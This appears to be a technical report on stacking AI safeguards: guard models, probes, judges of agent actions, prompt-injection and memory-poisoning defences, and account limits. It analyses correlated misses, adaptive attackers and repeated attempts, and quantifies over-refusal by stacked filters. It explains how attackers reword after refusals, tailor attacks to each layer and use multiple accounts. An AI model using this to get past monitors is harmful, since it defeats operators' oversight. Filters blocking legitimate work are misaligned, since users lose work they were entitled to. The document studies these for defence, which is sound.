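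Five of the study's conclusions depended on whether "review" counted as a catch or a miss. GPT-5.5 gave this answer for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, far more than any other layer. If "review" counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 misses 1.4% and is easily the most accurate judge. If it counts as a miss, GPT-5.5 misses 9.8%, similar to the other judges. GPT-5.5's correlation with the other judges and its value as a fourth judge also looked better when "review" counted as a catch. Counting it that way suits a system in which a person reliably handles each referral, but Yang had no data on how well people would do so. In a system without a reviewer, "review" should count as a miss if the referred action can still go ahead.

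Yang's study could not establish why the judges miss the same actions. Some actions may be harder for every judge, as the difficulty models showed. Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many layers outside the pair missed it, then estimated the share of excess joint misses that difficulty could explain. The estimate ranged from 31.8% to 61.8%, depending on which layers supplied the difficulty score and how "review" was counted. A better measure of difficulty might explain more of the excess, so the unexplained part is not evidence of a shared flaw.

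These results also don't cover someone who studies the rules and writes an action that matches none of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed did use an adaptive attacker in their measurements.

### Accuracy did not predict what a layer added

Yang also measured how many dangerous actions each layer would stop after three judges had missed them. Under the strict definition, the four possible trios of the four judges missed 98 actions in total, counting an action once for each trio that missed it. The remaining judge caught 22 of these and the rules caught 86, although the rules alone miss slightly more dangerous actions (13.9%) than the judges do on average (13.3%).

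An extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate by 20%, from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the stack still caught the same 86. On the unfamiliar set, where the pack had most of its effect, all four judges had already caught every dangerous action that the pack newly caught. Testing the rule layer alone would therefore have overstated the pack's benefit to these stacks.

Poor accuracy is no advantage either. A simple list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions by itself and caught 9 of the 98. It still stopped a few actions that three judges had let through, which could not be learned from its miss rate alone.

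### The same count for chat filters

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) provides a comparable count for chat content, without an attacker. Karne took 647 harmful requests and prepared three versions of each, which varied only in how explicitly they stated the harm. Google's Gemma 4 then answered or refused them, and seven filters scored them. Four of the filters were guard models, and three read Gemma's internal activity.

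Some filters' misses overlapped strongly with those of Gemma, the protected model. Gemma answered 52.6% of the least explicit requests at least once in eight tries, and one activation probe missed about 55% of the requests in this group. If the misses were independent, 29% would get past both. The catch rates Karne reports imply that about 41% did, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.5, so the probe was much less useful behind Gemma than its overall miss rate suggests. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the predicted share was 22% and the actual share about 24%.

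Karne then looked at the 344 requests that Gemma refused in their most explicit form but answered in a less explicit one. Of the 21 pairs of filters, 15 missed more of these requests together than multiplying their miss rates predicts, but the excess was modest. In the worst case, the guard models WildGuard and Qwen3Guard had 203 misses in common, against 180 predicted. One likely reason for the modest excess is that all 344 requests had already got past Gemma, so they vary less in difficulty than the original 647.

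The number of misses also depends on how many ordinary requests the stack is allowed to flag. With each filter set to flag 1% of ordinary requests, the best single filter missed 153 of the 344, and the best pair missed 108. But that pair flagged 1.8% of ordinary requests, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116 when Karne allowed it to flag the same share. When the two filters together could flag no more than 1%, the best pair missed 163, more than the best single filter.

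## Fourth step: test the whole stack against an attacker who adapts

A fixed set of test cases is enough for a pile of plates, because light does not change its polarization in response to the plates. But people who want something harmful from a chatbot can reword their request after every refusal. If they find wording that every filter classifies as legitimate, the request gets through however many filters there are, much as s-polarized light would all pass through the pile if something first rotated its polarization by 90°.

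Alotaibi and Ahmed found that this can greatly change a filter's miss rate. One of their activation probes blocked 89 of 100 harmful requests in their original wording, a miss rate of 11%. The probe blocked none of 300 requests that an automated attacker had adapted to it. One of their checks on wording blocked every request from one kind of attack and none from another, at the same threshold. A published miss rate for that check would depend almost entirely on which attacks the test set contained.

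Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. Yang's *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* likewise warns against relying on the number of multiplication-equivalent layers when an attacker targets the cases that all the layers miss.

### Three questions about one stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that are easy to confuse:

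- Do the same harmful aims get past each layer when the attacker adapts to each layer separately? An aim is what the attacker wants to obtain, whatever the wording.
- Do two layers miss the same input, word for word?
- What gets past the assembled stack when the attacker works against all the layers at once?

The answers can differ. Suppose an attacker gets the same answer past two filters with a different wording for each, and each filter would have caught the wording that fooled the other. Both filters can then be beaten for the same aim, but they don't miss the same input, and a stack of both might still block the attacker. Even a correct φ for shared inputs does not show whether an attacker could find new wording that gets past both.

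To answer all three, the researchers attacked their seven layers around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 that is easy to talk into harmful answers. This weakness was useful because a layer that never fails gives no information about shared failures. They then repeated the attacks on Llama-2-7b-chat, a model of the same size and year that refuses far more readily. They used 100 harmful aims and ran each attack three times. The attacker knew which layer it faced and began with attempts that had already worked on the unfiltered model. Where a layer had an adjustable threshold, the researchers set it to block 1% of 805 ordinary instructions.

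### How much two attacks agree when there is no filter

When the researchers attacked each layer on Vicuna separately, mostly the same aims got through. For the 15 pairs of layers that did not include the guard model, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Without a control, these correlations would look like strong evidence that the layers share blind spots.

The control was three runs of the same attack with no filter. Any two of these runs also succeeded on mostly the same aims, with φ values of 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, averaging 0.62. Only five of the 15 pairs of layers exceeded that average, by at most 0.026, much less than the spread of 0.094 among the control values. So no pair of layers is distinguishable from two attacks on an unprotected model. A second kind of attack led to the same conclusion. The layers fail together far more often than independent layers would, but this experiment gives no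 reason to attribute that to any particular combination of them.

Much of the agreement comes from difficulty, which the researchers measured by how often the attack succeeded on each aim with no filter in place. Holding difficulty constant reduced the average φ on Vicuna from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounts for 71% of the association. On Llama-2, φ fell from 0.285 to 0.187, so difficulty accounts for only 34%. The share depends on the model and the attack, so an evaluator cannot apply either number to another stack.

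The control needs several runs. On Llama-2, the first two runs without a filter agreed at φ = 0.50, and no pair of layers exceeded that. But the third run agreed with the first two at only 0.24 and 0.17, so the control was too unstable for any comparison. The attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 aims on Llama-2, so φ could change a lot if the results for a few aims differed between runs.

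To answer the question about shared inputs, the researchers collected the 800 final attempts from one full round of attacks on Vicuna and ran every layer on all of them. Two of the layers blocked nothing and passed on the model's own answers, so the φ between them was exactly 1. That value could be mistaken for perfect overlap between two working filters. Four of the seven layers passed on the model's own answers for nearly all the attempts. An evaluator can spot such layers by scoring the unfiltered model on the same inputs.

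That comparison also reveals layers that block many attempts but barely change the results. On Llama-2, one probe blocked 514 of 800 attempts, yet the results were almost identical to those with no filter (φ = 0.965), because nearly everything it blocked would have failed anyway. A wording check that blocked only 295 attempts changed the results far more.

### Attacking the assembled stack

A developer who has attacked each layer separately can predict the stack's result by counting the aims that got past every layer. This count allows for overlap between the layers, so it should be more accurate than multiplying their separate pass rates. The table compares the prediction with the results when the attacker targeted the assembled stack, over 300 attempts in each row.

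| Stack | Attempts that succeeded | Predicted from separate attacks | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, all seven layers | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Vicuna, six layers without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Vicuna, two checks on wording | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Vicuna, two probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Vicuna, one probe and the standing instruction | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Vicuna, one wording check and the vote on altered copies | 66% | 59% | 65% |
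| Llama-2, six layers without the guard model | 6.3% | 1.3% | 5.3% |

Without the guard model, six layers let through 57% of attempts, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. Based on the separate measurements, the expected rate was 47%, so the stack achieved less than half of the expected improvement. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone. On Llama-2, the six layers together also did no better than the strongest one.

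Multiplying the six success rates on Vicuna would have given 14%. But each rate already includes the model's own refusals, so multiplying them counts those refusals six times. Without any filter, the model resisted 26% of attempts. Anyone who multiplies figures for "the model with filter A" and "the model with filter B" makes the same mistake, even if the filters are independent.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 47% and 57% to interactions among the layers, some of which change the text or the answer that later layers see. Randomness in the attack could also explain much of the gap. Two runs against the unfiltered model each succeed on about 74% of the aims, but the correlation between their outcomes (φ) is 0.62, and both succeed on only 67%. Treating those runs as tests of two separate layers would give a predicted success rate of 67%, although the actual rate is about 74%.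 The gaps for the four pairs are about the same size. Under either explanation, a prediction from separate attacks is likely to be too favourable, and attacking the assembled stack avoids this problem.

In the seven-layer stack, the guard model alone cut the first attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, and adding the other six layers made no measurable difference. But it barely reduced the second attack's success rate, from 22% to 19%, even though that attack tried only a thirtieth as many candidates. The full stack's 2% comes from the first attack alone, and it depends on the guard model, the layer whose result changed most between the two attacks.

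Those results come from old, small models and from single requests rather than long conversations, so the percentages are weak evidence about the stacks around current models. They also don't show the most an attacker could achieve. Direct attacks on unfiltered Llama-2 succeeded only 15% of the time, but attacks developed against one of the layers succeeded 42% of the time when the researchers tried them on the same unfiltered model.

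The grading was also noisy. When the automated grader judged the same answer twice, its verdict on whether the attack had succeeded changed in 4.7% of comparisons. One of the researchers labelled 618 answers, most of them chosen for being hard to judge, and counted 494 successes where the automated graders had counted 402. Errors of this size could hide the differences among the six weaker layers, but could not explain the guard model's drop from 74% to 3%.

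Other researchers have defeated pipelines of safeguards one stage at a time, as Alotaibi and Ahmed note in their review of earlier work.

Newer systems can do much better, at least on a related problem. Anthropic tests its models against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. The tests of Claude Opus 5 used 129 browsing environments, with ten attempts in each. Attacks succeeded in 11 environments when the model ran by itself, and in none when a probe checked the incoming material and a classifier checked the agent's actions.

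Anthropic says the two layers fail independently because they act at different points. Their positions make that plausible, but finding no failures in 129 environments cannot confirm it. By the 3/N rule, that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2.3%, and the attacker had only ten attempts in each environment.

### What repeated tries do to a small leak

The two independent 5% filters of the opening example let through 0.25% of harmful requests. That is a rate per attempt, and a refused attacker can try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts gets through is

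1 − (1 − 0.0025)^N.

This is 1.2% for five attempts, 22% for 100 and 92% for 1,000. The attacker passes even odds at the 277th attempt.

If the provider closes the account after five attempts and the attacker cannot get another, the chance that at least one attempt gets through stays at 1.2%. Without that limit, the stack would have to let through only 0.0125% of attempts, a twentieth of its current rate, to keep the chance that low over 100 attempts. The account limit therefore reduces the risk as much as a third independent filter with a 5% miss rate would.

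The calculation for glass plates with trapped light has the same form. Let p be the chance that an attempt gets through, and let q be the chance that the provider closes the account after a failed attempt. The attacker's overall chance of success is

p × (1 + (1 − p)(1 − q) + [(1 − p)(1 − q)]² + …) = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)).

Each further term in the series represents one more failed attempt after which the attacker can try again. For two plates, the corresponding series contains powers of (1 − T)², the chance that light between the plates reflects off both and reaches the second plate again.

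When p is 0.25%, the attacker succeeds 20% of the time if q is 1%. If q is 20%, so that an account is closed after five failures on average, the attacker succeeds 1.2% of the time. If the provider closes the account after every failure, the attacker gets only one attempt, with a 0.25% chance of success. Fanning the plates similarly makes reflected rays leave the beam instead of returning to it.

Removing the light that reflects back can also reduce the number of layers a stack needs. *Design of fanned and wedged stacked plate polarizers for high power lasers* (1974) describes polarizers at the US Naval Research Laboratory that needed fewer plates than traditional designs and lost less of the wanted light.

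Some of the light trapped between the plates eventually escapes through the front of the pile, so a long enough pile still removes most of the s-polarized light. But if q is zero and the attacker never gives up, the formula gives a 100% chance of success for any leak above zero.

### Limits on accounts as a layer

A per-account limit works only if new accounts are hard to get. With 20 accounts and five attempts on each, the attacker is back to 100 attempts and a 22% chance of success. The user-level defence in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) depends on linking a person's activity across sessions to a stable identity, so an attacker can defeat it by using multiple accounts. One of the paper's suggestions is that providers require stronger identity or payment checks.

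*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could count such limits as part of a stack. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. The hypothetical developer in the paper checks users' identities and responds to repeated suspicious requests by suspending the account, then warning the user, and finally banning them. It also updates the model and classifiers every 24 hours using newly discovered attacks, so wording that works one day may fail the next.

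Banning testers during an evaluation would waste their time and make the results erratic. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose letting testers continue, but telling them when they would have been banned and adding a penalty to the time they have spent. A separate team works out the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks. The result is the time an attacker would need, which the developer can compare with the time people are likely to spend.

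For example, an attacker needs 400 attempts on average to get through a stack that leaks 0.25% per attempt. At two minutes each, that takes about 13 hours. If the provider closes each account after five attempts, the attacker needs about 80 accounts. Obtaining them adds 640 hours if each account takes eight hours to get, but only 80 minutes if each takes one minute.

Closing accounts can also harm legitimate users, because false flags accumulate. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate requests and someone sends 2,000 requests a year. If the flags are independent, that person has about a 5% chance of getting five or more in a year. People who work on security or biology would reach five sooner, since filters flag their requests more often. Counting only recent flags, or having a person review the account before closing it, would reduce this harm.

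### Why later tries are worth less

The 22% figure for 100 attempts assumes that every harmful request has the same 0.25% chance of getting through on each attempt. Suppose instead that 1% of requests get through on a quarter of attempts and the other 99% never do. The average is still 0.25% per attempt, but after 100 attempts only 1% of requests have got through, and more attempts don't raise that share.

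Real requests probably fall between those extremes. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) give each request its own fixed success rate and assume that these rates follow a Beta distribution. This distribution covers numbers between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β, with a mean of α/(α + β). The table uses α = 0.1 and β = 39.9, illustrative values chosen because they also give a mean of 0.25%.

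| Attempts per request | Same rate for every request | Rates follow the Beta distribution | 1% of requests can get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.76% |
| 100 | 22% | 12% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 28% | 1% |

Requests with high success rates get through early, so those that remain are the ones the stack handles well. In the Beta example, the first attempt succeeds 0.25% of the time on average, but among requests that have failed 100 times, the next attempt succeeds only 0.07% of the time. The same sorting happens in a veto stack, but there the requests that reach the deeper layers are the ones filters handle badly, which makes those layers less useful than the first.

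For a single request with success rate θ, the chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − θ)^N, which falls exponentially. When Feng and colleagues average this over the Beta distribution, the share of requests that have never got through falls more slowly, in proportion to N^(−α) once N is large. With α at 0.4, ten times as many attempts reduce that share to about 40% of what it was. So if 30% of requests have got through after 100 attempts, about 72% will have done so after 1,000. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports the same contrast between single problems and averages. It also reports that the average for one model, Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law because too few of its requests had success rates near zero.

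An evaluator can use this to avoid running thousands of attempts on every request. From 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate after 1,000 to within two percentage points on average, while a simpler method was off by twelve. They also found that one attack succeeded less often than another on the first attempt but more often within 15 attempts. Comparing two stacks on single attempts could therefore rank them wrongly for a persistent attacker.

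In Anthropic's prompt-injection tests, attack success rates varied widely between scenarios. In 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts each, 0.56% of attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, at least one attack would have succeeded in about 27 of them, but this happened in only 13. With probes added, 0.18% of attempts succeeded, in four scenarios instead of the expected 12. In another test, on agents that operate a computer's screen, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts succeeded. All of the roughly 15 successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, where about one attempt in 13 worked.

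How much protection this unevenness gives depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants one particular answer will probably fail even after hundreds of attempts, but one who would settle for any of 14 answers only has to get the least protected one. Evaluators should therefore report the share of aims achieved as well as the share of attempts that succeed, and state how many attempts were allowed.

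Unevenness also affects how much an account limit helps. In the Beta example, stopping the attacker after five attempts instead of 100 reduces their chance of success from 12% to 1.2%. If only 1% of requests can ever get through, the same limit reduces it from 1% to 0.76%, because most of those requests succeed within five attempts.

These calculations treat each request's success rate as fixed. An attacker who learns from refusals can raise it, so a forecast from the first 100 attempts may be too low. Anthropic's coding attacker had trained on earlier models, not on Opus 5, which may have kept its success rate down. But Anthropic gave the attacker 200 attempts at a known target, and notes that real attackers usually know their target less well and are more likely to be detected the more often they try.

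## Fifth step: count what the stack costs legitimate users

A legitimate request gets through a veto stack only if every layer passes it. If the layers wrongly refuse shares f₁, f₂ and so on of legitimate requests, and these false refusals are independent, the throughput of m layers is

(1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ).

Anthropic's original classifiers refused 0.38% of traffic. Three layers that each refuse that share together refuse 1.1%, and ten layers that each refuse 0.1% together refuse 1%. When the rates are this low, adding them gives nearly the same answer.

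P-polarized light follows the same law. A glass plate that absorbs 1% of it reduces throughput about ten times as much as a filter with a false refusal rate of 0.1%.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) provides data to check the law with a single layer. Without a filter, an agent that perceives and acts in a physical setting completed 61.87% of its harmless tasks. A filter called EMBGuard, which checked the agent's plans, raised false alarms on 26.76% of them. Multiplying 61.87% by the 73.24% not flagged predicts a completion rate of 45.3%, and the agent actually completed 45.15%. When the filter also received the view from the agent's camera, false alarms fell to 18.12%, and the predicted and measured completion rates were both 50.7%. However, the camera view also made the filter more likely to let attacks through.

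False refusals also add up over a long session, as with the per-session figure for Claude Fable 5. If a filter wrongly stops 0.05% of an agent's steps, a harmless job of 500 steps has a 22% chance of at least one interruption. With three such filters, the chance is 53%. The harmless sessions in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) are up to 1.02 million tokens long, so a monitor has many chances to raise a false alert.

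### A figure of merit for a further layer

Suppose a further layer cuts the remaining misses by a factor k and passes a share t of the legitimate requests that reach it. A convenient figure of merit is

ln k / (−ln t).

When the layer refuses few legitimate requests, the denominator is almost exactly its false refusal rate. A layer with a merit of 300 that refuses 1% of legitimate requests cuts misses about 20-fold.

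Because merit is calculated with logarithms, a stack of identical, independent layers has the same merit as each of its members, so we can compare one strict layer with several lenient ones. A filter that cuts misses 20-fold and refuses 0.38% of legitimate requests has a merit of about 790. One that cuts misses only threefold but refuses 0.1% has a merit of about 1,100. If their misses are independent, three of the lenient filters would cut misses 27-fold and refuse 0.3% of legitimate requests, so they would catch more than the strict filter while refusing fewer legitimate requests.

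Overlapping misses lower the merit because they reduce k but not the layer's own false refusals. In the agent-action data from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Claude Opus wrongly flagged 16 of the 379 harmless actions, and Claude Haiku flagged 18. Opus alone cut the number of dangerous actions getting through from 560 to 59. Haiku also let 59 through, and adding Opus behind it cut that number only to 29.

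| Layer | Misses cut by a factor of | Wanted input lost | Figure of merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass plate that absorbs 1%, reflected light leaves | 1.4 | 1% | 31 |
| 5% filter behind another, independent misses | 20 | 0.38% | 790 |
| 5% filter behind another, φ = 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.38% | 290 |
| Opus judging agent actions alone | 9.5 | 4.2% | 52 |
| Opus behind Haiku, independent false alarms | 2.0 | 4.2% | 16 |

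The two Opus rows aren't comparable with the rows above them, because they come from actions chosen to be informative, and the false alarm rate on ordinary work is probably lower. Comparing the two Opus rows with each other shows that the overlap reduced Opus's merit by about two thirds.

Models with similar accuracy scores can differ greatly in merit. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares guard models with each set to flag at most 5% of safe items. The guard model it introduces catches 78.6% of harmful requests at that limit. A DeepSeek model has almost the same F1 score, 88.5% against 88.8%, but catches only 46.6%. If both flag the full 5% of safe items, their merits are about 30 and 12.

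The figure of merit is a rate of exchange, so an operator can't use it to decide when to stop adding layers. Every plate in a pile has the same merit, yet each plate after the twelfth removes more p-polarized than s-polarized light. For filters, the point at which each new layer blocks more legitimate than harmful traffic depends on how much harmful traffic there was to begin with.

### When harmful requests are rare

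Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a stack refuses 99% of harmful requests and 0.05% of legitimate ones. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are harmful, and the stack refuses 99 of them. It also refuses about 5,000 legitimate requests, or roughly 50 for each harmful one it refuses.

On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, 99.95% of the same stack's refusals would be correct. Only the share of harmful requests (the base rate) has changed. If it were 1%, about 95% of the refusals would be correct.

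*SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian), corrects for this by recalculating precision for base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. It uses the lower confidence limit on the catch rate and the upper limit on the false flag rate. Using these limits matters most when a filter flags no harmless text in testing, because the usual estimate of its precision is then 100% at any base rate. By the 3/N rule, a clean result on 300 harmless cases is compatible with a false refusal rate of 1%. At that rate, if one request in 100,000 were harmful, the filter would refuse about 1,000 legitimate requests for each harmful one it stopped.

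To show that the false refusal rate is below 0.05%, operators need about 6,000 harmless cases without a false flag. They can easily collect harmless cases from live traffic. If harm is as rare as in this example, the share of traffic the stack refuses is roughly equal to its false refusal rate.

Once the first layer has stopped most harmful requests, a second layer refuses many more legitimate requests for each harmful one it stops. In the example, one request in 10 million is harmful and still gets through. For every 10 million requests, adding an independent filter that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 0.05% of legitimate ones would turn away another 5,000 legitimate requests and stop 0.95 harmful ones on average. That is more than 5,000 wrongful refusals per harmful request stopped. If the filter misses a third of the harmful requests that reach it because its misses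 overlap with the first layer's, the figure rises to about 7,500.

Whether five thousand refusals are too many depends on the harm they prevent. That number would be absurd to prevent one insult, but might be well justified to prevent serious help with a biological weapon. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic explains that it started with a very broad biology classifier so that it could give users access to the model while work on the safeguards continued.

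The price of a false refusal also varies. When a classifier stops an answer midway, Anthropic charges for the request and the part already written. If the user has turned on automatic switching and a weaker model takes over, Anthropic charges for that answer separately. It does not charge for requests blocked before any output, except in the categories where its false positive rates are lowest.

### Overlap helps, and interaction takes the gain away

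When layers wrongly refuse the same requests, a veto stack refuses fewer legitimate requests in total, but those refusals affect fewer people. Suppose 1% of legitimate requests look suspicious, and each of ten filters refuses a tenth of only those requests. Each filter then refuses 0.1% of all legitimate requests, and the ten together refuse 0.65%, compared with 1% if every request were equally likely to be refused. But the people who send the suspicious-looking requests have 65% of them refused. Absorption in glass affects all the p-polarized light equally, whereas filters can repeatedly refuse the same nurse or network engineer.

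Alotaibi and Ahmed measured both the overlap and the effect of assembling the stack. They ran their seven layers around Vicuna on 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones, and on 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. They counted a false refusal whenever the user got no answer, whether a filter or the model was responsible.

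| | 100 harmless counterparts refused | 400 borderline prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna alone | 8% | 16% |
| Either check on wording | 8% | 16% |
| Early-layer probe | 15% | 17% |
| Vote on altered copies | 20% | 31% |
| Middle-layer probe | 26% | 25% |
| Guard model | 26% | 35% |
| Standing instruction | 39% | 86% |
| Refused by at least one layer, measured singly | 60% | 90% |
| Predicted if the layers refused independently | 81% | 97% |
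| Assembled stack | 83% | 99.5% |

When the layers were tested separately, 60 of the 100 harmless counterparts were refused by at least one layer. The total would have been 81 if the refusals were independent, and 39, the number the standing instruction refused, if they overlapped completely. So the overlap seems to spare 21 harmless prompts that independent layers would have refused.

Part of that saving is an artefact, because multiplying the layers' figures again counts Vicuna's own refusals once per layer. If every layer refuses whatever Vicuna refuses, and only the additional refusals are independent, the prediction falls to about 68%. The overlap among those additional refusals then saves about 8 prompts. On the borderline set, the same correction gives about 92%, close to the 90% observed.

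Assembling the stack more than cancelled the saving. It refused all 60 of those prompts and another 23 that no layer refused alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals mainly to the two layers that change the model's input. The standing instruction changes its context, and the voting procedure replaces the prompt with altered copies. A model that would answer despite either change alone may refuse when both are applied. The guard model seems to contribute little to the extra refusals, since the stack without it still refused 82%, compared with 56% when the remaining six layers were measured separately.

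Going from the guard model alone to all seven layers raised refusals of the harmless counterparts from 26% to 83% but had no measurable effect on the first attacker's success. The standing instruction caused the most refusals of harmless requests on both sets and did not reduce the attacker's success.

Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals than this. The researchers had set the probes to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, but at the same threshold the middle-layer probe blocked 26% of the harmless counterparts. Throughput measured on everyday requests therefore doesn't apply to people whose work resembles misuse. Results from a second model, Llama-2, don't settle whether the interaction is general. It refused half of the harmless counterparts before the researchers added any filter, and all of them with all seven layers in place.

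### Defences that spoil each other's input

This kind of interaction is more likely in agents, because each defence may rewrite text that a later defence or tool needs. *DEFENSE COMPOSER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 13 defences against prompt injection, singly and in stacks of up to four. Each configuration was tested on 40 harmless tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging, and in 240 runs with an attack. The agent and the defences that needed a model used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

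| Defences | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Mean time on harmless tasks | Tokens used (no defence = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 13.3% | 15 s | 1.00 |
| Marking outside text, restricting tools | 77.5% | 0.4% | 23 s | 0.60 |
| Checking actions, removing commands from text | 50% | 0% | 935 s | 3.03 |
| Four-defence stack | 5% | 0% | 11 s | 3.14 |

The four-defence stack marks outside text, neutralizes suspicious passages, checks the agent's actions and removes text that looks like a command. With only one of these defences in place, the agent completed between 57.5% and 72.5% of the tasks. With all four, it completed 5%, or two tasks out of 40. The throughput law, applied to their separate losses, predicts about 40% for the stack. Even if no two defences made the agent fail the same task, it would still have completed 30%.

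Chen and colleagues compared each of the 38 failures with runs of the same task under single defences and smaller stacks. In 18 cases, the defences' combined restrictions caused a failure that no single defence caused alone. In another 12, an earlier defence had changed or removed information that a later step needed. Only six matched a failure that a single defence had already produced, and two remained unclear.

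In one case, an agent had to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. The command remover skips any text shorter than eight characters, so alone it would have left the title unchanged. But the marking defence had already inserted markers that made the title long enough to be checked. The command remover treated "Help" as an instruction and deleted it, so the agent wrote only "me". Running the two defences in the opposite order fixed the problem.

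Repairs of this kind can recover much of the loss. When Chen and colleagues recorded where the cleaned text had come from, the four-defence stack completed 35% of harmless tasks instead of 5%, and still no attack succeeded. That is close to the 40% from the throughput law, as expected if the repair removed most of the interaction and left the losses each defence causes on its own. They also wrote 11 general rules for combining defences and gave them to a coding agent, which repaired six other pairs. Completion of harmless tasks on those pairs rose from 66.7% to 100%, though each pair was tested on only eight.

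How much the stack reduces task completion depends heavily on the model. With the unrepaired four-defence stack, Qwen-Max completed 47.5% of the tasks, down from 77.5% without defences, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 50%, down from 82.5%. The 5% figure therefore applies only to one stack with one model, which often produced malformed tool calls. However, the stack had the lowest completion rate with all three models.

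Interaction between defences can also help legitimate users. Restricting the agent's tools alone cut task completion to 52.5%, but adding the markers around outside text raised it to 77.5%, well above the 61% that the throughput law predicts from the two defences separately. With 40 tasks, some of that difference could be chance.

A low attack success rate can mean that the agent does very little. Attacks tailored to the complete stack succeeded 8% of the time against all four defences and 8% of the time against just the pair that marks text and restricts tools, so the deeper stack lost tasks without giving extra protection.

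Delay can also be a misleading measure. The four-defence stack was faster than the undefended agent because it usually failed early. Checking actions took 3.8 times as long as using no defence, and removing commands took 7.6 times as long. Using both took 61 times as long but used only about three times as many tokens. Some of that delay may come from the model provider's rate limits, so the token count is probably a more reliable guide to how much computation the defences use.

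### Small average costs can hide withheld information

In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured a set of defences with much lower overhead, and reported token counts for that reason. The defences protect an agent's long-term memory against poisoning, in which someone plants text that the agent later retrieves as fact. Bhowmik tested each configuration three times on five long, harmless conversations with 255 questions.

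| Defence | Extra tokens | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Search for known attack phrases | 0% | nothing |
| Check on who wrote the text | 0% | nothing |
| Model that screens each message before storage | 1.5% | 0.4% of messages |
| Model that screens each memory on retrieval | 3.0% | 2.2% of retrieved memories |
| All four | 4.5% | 0.4% of messages, 1.3% of retrieved memories |

The defences' extra token use added up, and no defence measurably reduced the accuracy of the agent's answers. The retrieval screen changed accuracy by +0.6 percentage points (95% interval −2.6 to +3.8). Accuracy rose by 4.7 points with all four defences, but Bhowmik does not count this as a benefit, because blocking one message changes which memories the agent stores afterwards.

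Accuracy reflected only part of the retrieval screen's effect. Each question draws on ten memories, so a 2.2% chance of losing each one would affect about 20% of questions if the losses were independent. The losses clustered somewhat, so 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory. A reviewer who did not know how the agent had answered examined 50 of the withheld memories. According to the final labels, only two were withheld for good reason. Another 26 were relevant to the question, although only three of those losses turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

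These results are weak evidence that stacking generally does little harm to legitimate users. Two of the four defences never blocked anything, and one of those, the authorship check, could not have, because the data did not record where messages came from. The screen before storage blocked only three messages per run, which left little opportunity for the defences to interact.

Bhowmik also had to correct an earlier estimate that the retrieval screen lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. In that comparison, the protected agent used a different answering model from the unprotected one, and changing the model without adding any defence accounted for 2.9 of the 4.4 points. A fair test of how much a defence lowers accuracy has to use the same answering model with and without the defence.

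The count of false refusals also has to cover ordinary work. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector whose developers first measured false alarms only on sessions that contained poisoned memories but leaked nothing. They then ran it on 4,360 harmless sessions, in which agents stored meeting times, deadlines and contact details. The detector raised an alarm in every session where the agent recalled a memory before sending a message, whether it recalled one or five. Blocking on those alarms would stop all work of that kind, however few false refusals the other layers made.

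## Sixth step: choose a further layer by what it adds

In a veto stack, a further layer reduces harm only by catching harmful requests that the existing layers miss. Its value is the share of those misses it catches, weighed against the false refusals, delay and computing it adds. Its accuracy on harmful requests in general can be a poor guide to that share.

Suppose a stack misses 2% of harmful requests and the operator is considering two filters. Filter A misses only 5% of harmful requests overall, but 80% of those that the stack misses. Filter B misses 40% overall, and also 40% of those that the stack misses. Adding A lowers the joint miss rate to 1.6%, and adding B lowers it to 0.8%. The stack therefore misses half as many harmful requests with B as with A, although B on its own misses eight times as many as A.

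A cuts the remaining misses by a factor of 1.25 and B by a factor of 2.5. B could refuse about four times as many legitimate requests as A and still have the same figure of merit. This comparison counts only refusals of requests that the existing stack would have passed. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a layer unlike the others tends to add many of these refusals.

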